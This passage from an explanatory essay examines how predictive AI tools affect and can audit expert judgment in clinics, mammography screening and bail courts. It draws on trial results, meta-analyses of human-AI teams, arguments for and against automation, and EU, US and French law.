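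The raw rates favor one group and the adjusted ratio favors the other, probably because the groups had different mixes of patients. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others, and another supplied 2% and 13%. Suppose treatment fails for 4% of patients in one clinic and 1% in another, and the tool cuts both rates by a quarter, to 3% and 0.75%. If the first clinic has three-quarters of the patients seen with the tool but only a quarter of those seen without it, the overall failure rates are 2.4% with the tool and 1.75% without, so the tool looks harmful even though it helps in both clinics.

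The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the tool's advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424 (about 92% in total), and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Since clinicians ignored the advice in only 232 cases, at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed it fully or partly.

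The review departed from good practice in ways that favor the tool, so these figures may make clinicians look more careless than they were. The panel had to see the model's advice to rate it, so it knew what the model had advised when it judged the clinician. It worked from the record, and the clinician may have had a good reason for the decision that nobody wrote down. The sample also contained only red alerts, so it can't show how often the tool failed to warn when it should have.

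### Why better decisions did not show in patients' outcomes

The first explanation is that the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Suppose clinicians' errors cause half of all treatment failures, and the tool prevents 15% of the errors. The failure rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.85%. With about 4,700 patients in each group, chance typically moves the difference between the groups by about 0.3 percentage points, twice the benefit. Detecting a benefit that small would take roughly 130,000 patients in each group, even before allowing for differences between clinicians. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that Bilal Mateen, a senior author, told NPR it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

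Many primary care patients also get better whatever the clinician does, as the trial's co-author Alastair Denniston says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The 2025 study supports him. Reviewers found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet among patients who answered a follow-up call eight days later, only 4.3% of those treated without the tool were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those whose clinicians had it.

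Some benefits would take longer than 14 days to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, his cold would probably have cleared up, and the visit could have counted as a success.

Patients' own reports can even make bad care look better than good care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients who expected a prescription may have been satisfied because they got one.

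The notes may also have improved more than the care did. Clinicians in the trial could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so a reviewer might have rated the tool's wording as the clinician's reasoning. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in the specific actions they could check, such as correct antibiotic use for fever or starting treatment for high blood pressure, though some of those comparisons involved few patients. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 that the model cost to run.

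The trial may also have understated what the tool can do. The two groups worked in the same clinics and could pick up each other's habits, and Penda Health already gave its clinicians regular audits and feedback. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, and clinicians often didn't. It tested GPT-4o, and newer models may give better advice.

An auditor who wants to know whether feedback has improved care should choose, in advance, a measure that is close to the decision but that a better-written note can't improve, such as a laboratory result that confirms the diagnosis. Patients' outcomes are a realistic test where serious events are common. In a trial that Ivers and Foy describe, about 20 of 40 French surgical departments received quarterly charts of their own complications and discussed them in team meetings. Their patients' risk of a major adverse event after digestive surgery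 fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the other departments, and fewer of their patients died.

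## Where checking a decision turns into making it

A hospital that finds a blind spot in its doctors' judgment will often want them to see the reference model's output before the next patient goes home. That may prevent harm, but it makes the next audit harder, because the doctors' judgments will then depend partly on the model used to check them.

### Degrees of influence

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) sorts decision systems into four kinds: people get no algorithmic information, they get a prediction, they get a prediction and a recommendation, or a rule determines the result. An auditor also needs to know when the output arrives, and adding timing gives six arrangements. The last column of the table describes the usual position, not the law of any one country.

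| Arrangement | Who decides first | What a disagreement triggers | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report after the fact | The expert | A review of closed cases | The expert |
| Check after the expert commits | The expert | A second look before the decision takes effect | Whoever makes the final decision |
| Alert during the decision | The expert, who hasn't finished | A warning to read or acknowledge | The expert, and the institution if it chose bad alerts |
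| Recommendation shown first | The model | Nothing, since the expert may ignore it | The expert, though blame may shift to whoever issued the recommendation |
| Default needing a justified override | The model | A written reason, sometimes a review | The expert for an override, the institution for the default |
| Model alone | The model | Nothing, unless the person affected appeals | The institution that uses the model |

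Using a model to check a judgment after the expert has recorded it can change the decision, but it preserves the expert's original judgment for an audit. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score passed a set limit, the scan went to a consensus meeting even if the radiologists had not flagged it. The three readings together did better than the usual two, and the radiologists' unaided readings stayed on record.

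Further down the table, AI Consult in Kenya is an alert. For a model working alone, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist checking its results. The software caught 87.2% of those who had eye damage and cleared 90.7% of those who didn't.

A model's official role doesn't determine how much influence it has. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a judge who faces an audit or a public backlash after departing from a recommendation. These consequences make the judge follow the recommendation more often, even though it contains no more information. The paper advises issuing a recommendation less often when the consequences of departing from it become more serious. A court that requires judges to justify in writing every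 release against the tool's advice should therefore reserve "detain" for clearer cases.

*Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) examines how a designer can also choose recommendations to steer the expert. Suppose a judge always settles halfway between their own estimate and the tool's. If the judge thinks the risk is 50% and the designer wants the judge to act on 30%, the tool can display 10%. The judge still signs the order, but the designer has determined the result, and the 10% is not an honest estimate of the risk.

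### A recommendation does more than a prediction

Kentucky's courts provide a rare chance to separate the effect of a prediction from that of a recommendation. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the state's pretrial tool, which added up points for twelve facts about a defendant and classified the risk as low, moderate or high for the judge. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but the risk calculation stayed the same. Judges now received a recommendation of leniency for a defendant with 13 points but not for one with 14.

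Before the law, judges set no money bail in 32% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. Albright compared the change in these cases with the change in high-risk ones and found that the law increased lenient decisions by 50%. Near the cutoff, the increase was about 40%.

Some of this increase could have come from the prediction, because the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, an increase of 30% to 40% near the cutoff is due to the recommendation alone. She also looked at people with minor charges and no risk factors, because judges would learn nothing new from seeing them labeled "low risk". Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

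Albright explains that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face for a visible mistake, because some of the blame now falls on the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime. The results fit that explanation, but judges may also have read the law as a statement of what the legislature wanted and complied. Under either explanation, an auditor who compared decisions before and after June 2011 would be wrong to conclude that the judges had become better at estimating risk.

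Albright also cites a study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, in which mistakes in calculating the recommended sentence changed the sentences judges gave. But *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study in which algorithmic advice changed people's predictions in only 7% of cases. The source of the advice may matter, since a legislature has more authority over a judge than an experimenter has over a volunteer.

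### What experts do when the model is wrong

Automation bias is easiest to measure when researchers plant errors. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

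A missing warning can also mislead. In a set of cases that an AI had missed, ten British screening readers found a median of 71% of cancers unaided but only 39% with the AI's prompts. The study was small and, like Dratsch and colleagues, the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with errors, so neither result shows how often such mistakes happen in a clinic. But both show that a reader's agreement with a model is weak evidence that the model is right.

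An obvious remedy is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 American clinicians. Each clinician chose treatments for nine written cases of acute breathing failure caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, half of the clinicians saw all the predictions. The other half saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of predictions that were mostly wrong (about 11% were right). The table covers only the conditions whose predictions were marked for hiding.

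| | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without needing it | Needed treatment but didn't get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Wrong predictions hidden, with a message | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions eliminated the extra overtreatment but not the extra undertreatment. Clinicians may have taken the absence of a pneumonia prediction as a hint that the patient didn't have pneumonia, although each had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. The increase in undertreatment was concentrated among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice.

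All the clinicians did their unaided cases first, so tiredness could explain some of the drop from 62%. It can't explain the difference between the two AI groups, which the researchers formed at random. The estimates are also imprecise, so the difference between 62% and 55% could be due to chance.

### Why later records can't audit the experts

Once experts see a model's predictions before deciding, their judgments are no longer independent of the model. Suppose a model estimates a 5% risk for a group of patients whose true risk is 15%, and doctors who would have admitted most of them send them home after seeing the estimate. An auditor who looks for disagreements between the doctors and the model would find none.

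Other measures fail in the same way. Noise will fall because all the doctors are responding to the same number. A doctor who copies a well-calibrated model will look well calibrated. The test that swaps judgments between matching patients may find no private information, either because the doctors have none or because they have stopped using it.

Acting on a model's predictions also changes the outcomes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* argues that a prediction in use is an intervention. If a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of sepsis and the alert leads to treatment that prevents half the cases, 15 patients will develop it instead of 30. The model will then appear to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If it were retrained on these records, it would assign such patients a lower risk and stop warning about them.

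The best remedy is to withhold the model on a random share of cases. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael, Greiner and their colleagues gave the judge a risk assessment in a randomly chosen share of bail hearings. The tool recommended either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the 943 cases where the judge didn't see it and 75.5% of the 948 where the judge did. The 5.6-point gap measures how much the tool influenced the judge, and it couldn't be found in the records of a court that always uses the tool.

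The design also avoids part of the missing-outcome problem. Suppose 1,000 cases go to a judge without the tool and 1,000 to a judge with it.

| | Released | Returned to court | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 700 | 600 | 100 |
| With the tool | 720 | 625 | 95 |

Nobody knows how many of the people held would have returned. But because chance decided which cases had the tool, the number who would return if released is about the same in both groups. If 25 more of them went free in one group, 25 fewer were held needlessly. So

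change in errors = change in releases that ended in a missed date − change in releases that ended in a return = −5 − 25 = −30.

The calculation assumes that the tool affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if a judge told a defendant about the score. In the real trial, the judge's error rate was the same with and without the recommendations.

If a tool is withheld in half of all cases, a judge may learn its patterns from the other half and apply them anyway, in which case it would be better to withhold it from some judges altogether. Results for one tool also may not hold for another. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulated judges who pay less attention to less accurate recommendations, and found that a trial of a poor tool would underestimate the effect of giving judges recommendations. The study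 by Jabbour and colleagues suggests telling experts that the model is turned off at random, since they may otherwise treat its absence as information.

If withholding the model would be unsafe, the expert can record a judgment before seeing its output. This preserves most of the evidence, although an expert who knows a check is coming may put less effort into the first answer.

### Whether unaided skill fades

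Withholding a model shows how experts perform without it now, which may differ from how they performed before it was introduced. The main evidence that skills fade comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed by Sánchez, covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers did without AI. They found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their centers adopted the software, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

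The study compared two periods, so something other than the software may have changed. In particular, once a center has the software, the patients examined without it may not be typical.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used the software. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

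| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found neither lasting improvement nor loss of skill. The odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were 0.95 times the original odds, with a plausible range of 0.82 to 1.11. In the Polish study, the odds after exposure were 0.69 times the odds before it.

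The two studies may not contradict each other. In a trial that Sánchez cites, the software's benefit came mainly from adenomas under 10 mm, and many of the extra adenomas found with it were 5 mm or smaller. The Norwegian measure leaves out most growths of that size, so it could miss a loss of skill in finding them. The Norwegian endoscopists also stopped using the software completely, whereas the Polish ones worked in centers that routinely used it and may have relaxed when it was off. Deskilling is not yet an established effect, but the possibility is a reason to keep measuring unaided performance.

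### Whether the two together beat either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, where 0.5 counts as medium. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23), and the shortfall was slightly larger in tasks that required choosing between fixed options (−0.27).

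The result depended on who was better to begin with. When the people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made things worse (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design throughout, accuracy was as follows:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
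| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. People who could barely spot a fake review also couldn't tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

Two years later Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and summarize 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. People working with AI again outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). Part of the shortfall may come from the comparison, because choosing the higher score in each experiment tends to favor scores raised by luck. The 2026 analysis covers only generative AI, so the 2024 review is closer to the predictive models that auditors use.

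In both reviews, dividing the work looks more promising than having a person second-guess every output. The 2024 review found only three experiments that had tried it, too few to draw a conclusion. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that split the work did significantly better than those that didn't, though the experiments may have differed in other ways.

### A model that decides who looks

The largest test of dividing work between AI and experts is the Swedish mammography trial (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *The Lancet*), which included about 106,000 women. For half of them, AI sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist read each low-risk or intermediate-risk scan and two read each high-risk scan, with the AI as decision support. For the other half, two radiologists read each scan without AI.

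AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and cut the number of readings by 44%, as Sánchez reports. The main question was whether more cancers would slip through and surface in the two years before the next screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives the counts:

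| | Women | Cancers found at screening | Cancers surfacing later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-supported reading | 53,043 | 338 | 82 |
| Standard double reading | 52,872 | 262 | 93 |

The trial achieved its aim of showing that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse. The drop from 93 to 82 is small enough to be due to chance.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer surfaced later. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have shown themselves within two years. Many may be cancers that doctors can now treat early, but some may never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths. The extra cancers also account for part of the reported rise in sensitivity, the share of all cancers found at screening, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Even if 93 cancers had surfaced later in the AI group, as in the other group, its sensitivity would have been 78%.

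In the trial, radiologists decided which women to call back, with the AI's support, but the AI alone decided whether a second radiologist would read the scan. If the only reader of a "low-risk" scan misses a cancer, no second radiologist can catch it, and an auditor has no second reading to compare with the first. A screening program could keep that check by sending a random few percent of low-risk scans to two readers who don't know why they received them.

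### The case for letting the model decide

If most overrides make decisions worse, letting judges override a predictive tool does avoidable harm, both to defendants they jail needlessly and to victims of people they should not have released. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the tool when they overrode it.

When a person is less accurate than the model, combining their judgments usually gives less accurate decisions than using the model alone, and showing the person the model's output doesn't fix this. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

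Ludwig and Mullainathan blame the failures of court algorithms on careless construction, and argue that a fragile algorithm is easier to improve than a fallible decision-maker. Once someone finds a fault in a model, a developer can correct it everywhere at once. Ludwig and Mullainathan also cite a study in which immigration judges were 7% less likely to rule for the applicant when it was 10 degrees hotter outdoors. Telling judges about this may not remove the effect, but a model that doesn't use temperature as an input can't have the problem.

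This argument holds only where the model makes the actual decision better than the expert does, and that varies from place to place. In Dane County, the tool alone was less accurate than the judge and tended to recommend cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. If a court there had abolished overrides because of the 90% figure, its decisions would have gotten worse.

### The case against

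Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that certain uses of models should count as illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. They mean systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then decide about that person on the strength of the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential systems, and found at least partial evidence for each of seven objections in every one:

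- A good prediction doesn't show which action will help.
- The recorded outcome differs from what the institution cares about.
- The people in the training data differ from the people the system judges.
- Nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately.
- The system performs worse for some groups, and adjusting the algorithm can't fix that.
- A proper appeals process uses up the savings.
- People change their behavior to get a better score.

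They illustrate the objections with an imaginary state that replaces the minimum driving age with a prediction of accidents. Families move to richer neighborhoods to improve their children's scores. Because accidents are rare, the developers train the model on speeding instead. As a result, safety improves less than the developers promised.

Some of these objections also apply to people. Judges predict badly too, and defendants can try to impress them. Wang and colleagues don't show in their case studies that the experts did better, but they compare models with written rules as well as with experts. They point out that simple formulas can be about as accurate as machine learning on many tasks, and that anyone can calculate them by hand and challenge them. An institution that wants to remove discretion can therefore use a written rule or simple formula instead of a model that few people can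 inspect.

An expert can notice something important to a case that the model was not built to predict, such as a defendant's threats to a partner. Even an accurate forecast that a defendant will miss court does not determine whether jail, supervision or a reminder is the best response.

Models can fail when they are used in new conditions. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), where it detected 54.1% of cancers against 43.7% for the first human reader. When the researchers ran it on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites, the data had shifted enough that they had to reset its threshold. They could discover this safely because no one was acting on the system's output yet.

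American hospitals were less careful with the Epic Sepsis Model. According to Sánchez, hundreds of them used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could not have noticed these error rates because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

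Full automation also removes the evidence that would reveal a model's errors. If a model alone decides who goes to jail, no one sees what the jailed defendants would have done if released, and there are no lenient judges left to compare the model with. A lender can approve a random few of the applicants its model rejects and see who repays, but a court would find it much harder to justify releasing a random few of the defendants its model classifies as dangerous.

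Someone has to be accountable for the decision and explain it to the person it affects. Sánchez describes doctors as trapped, because they may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring a correct one if they reject it. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Automating the decision would free doctors from this trap, but only by moving the responsibility to a hospital or supplier that may find the decision just as hard to explain.

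The arguments against automation are much stronger for bail than for diabetic eye screening. The screening result is close to what doctors care about, a specialist can check a positive result before anyone treats the patient, and repeated screening offers another chance to catch a missed case. For bail, people disagree about what the model should predict, and no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. In either field, an audit that finds one blind spot by itself justifies only a check on cases of that kind, made after the expert has reached a decision.

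### What the law says

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI in an annex, including some in courts, policing, lending and emergency triage. Article 6(3)(c) exempts a system that detects decision-making patterns, or deviations from earlier ones, provided that it isn't meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review. The Act's example is software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading.

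The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, even one used for an audit. Profiling includes using people's data to predict their health, reliability or behavior, so a reference model that estimates each defendant's chance of missing court profiles people. The exemption also doesn't cover AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device. It best fits tools that analyze only the decisions. The Act also excludes systems that exist solely for scientific research, and this exclusion may cover many academic audits.

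The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for the listed uses until December 2027 at the latest, so an institution needs to check the amended dates.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

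In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 of the GDPR to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An institution therefore can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the model outputs.

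In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device, so it doesn't need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on it. Software that analyzes medical images doesn't qualify. In 2022 guidance, the FDA warned about automation bias, particularly in urgent decisions that leave no time for such a review. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026 and relaxed its approach to some software that offers only a single recommendation.

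A French law of March 23, 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional practices. Violators face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to €300,000. Comparing lenient judges with strict ones, or testing each judge for prediction mistakes, requires knowing who decided each case. Researchers who took the names from published French judgments to do this would probably break the law, but an audit of a whole court's decisions doesn't need the names.
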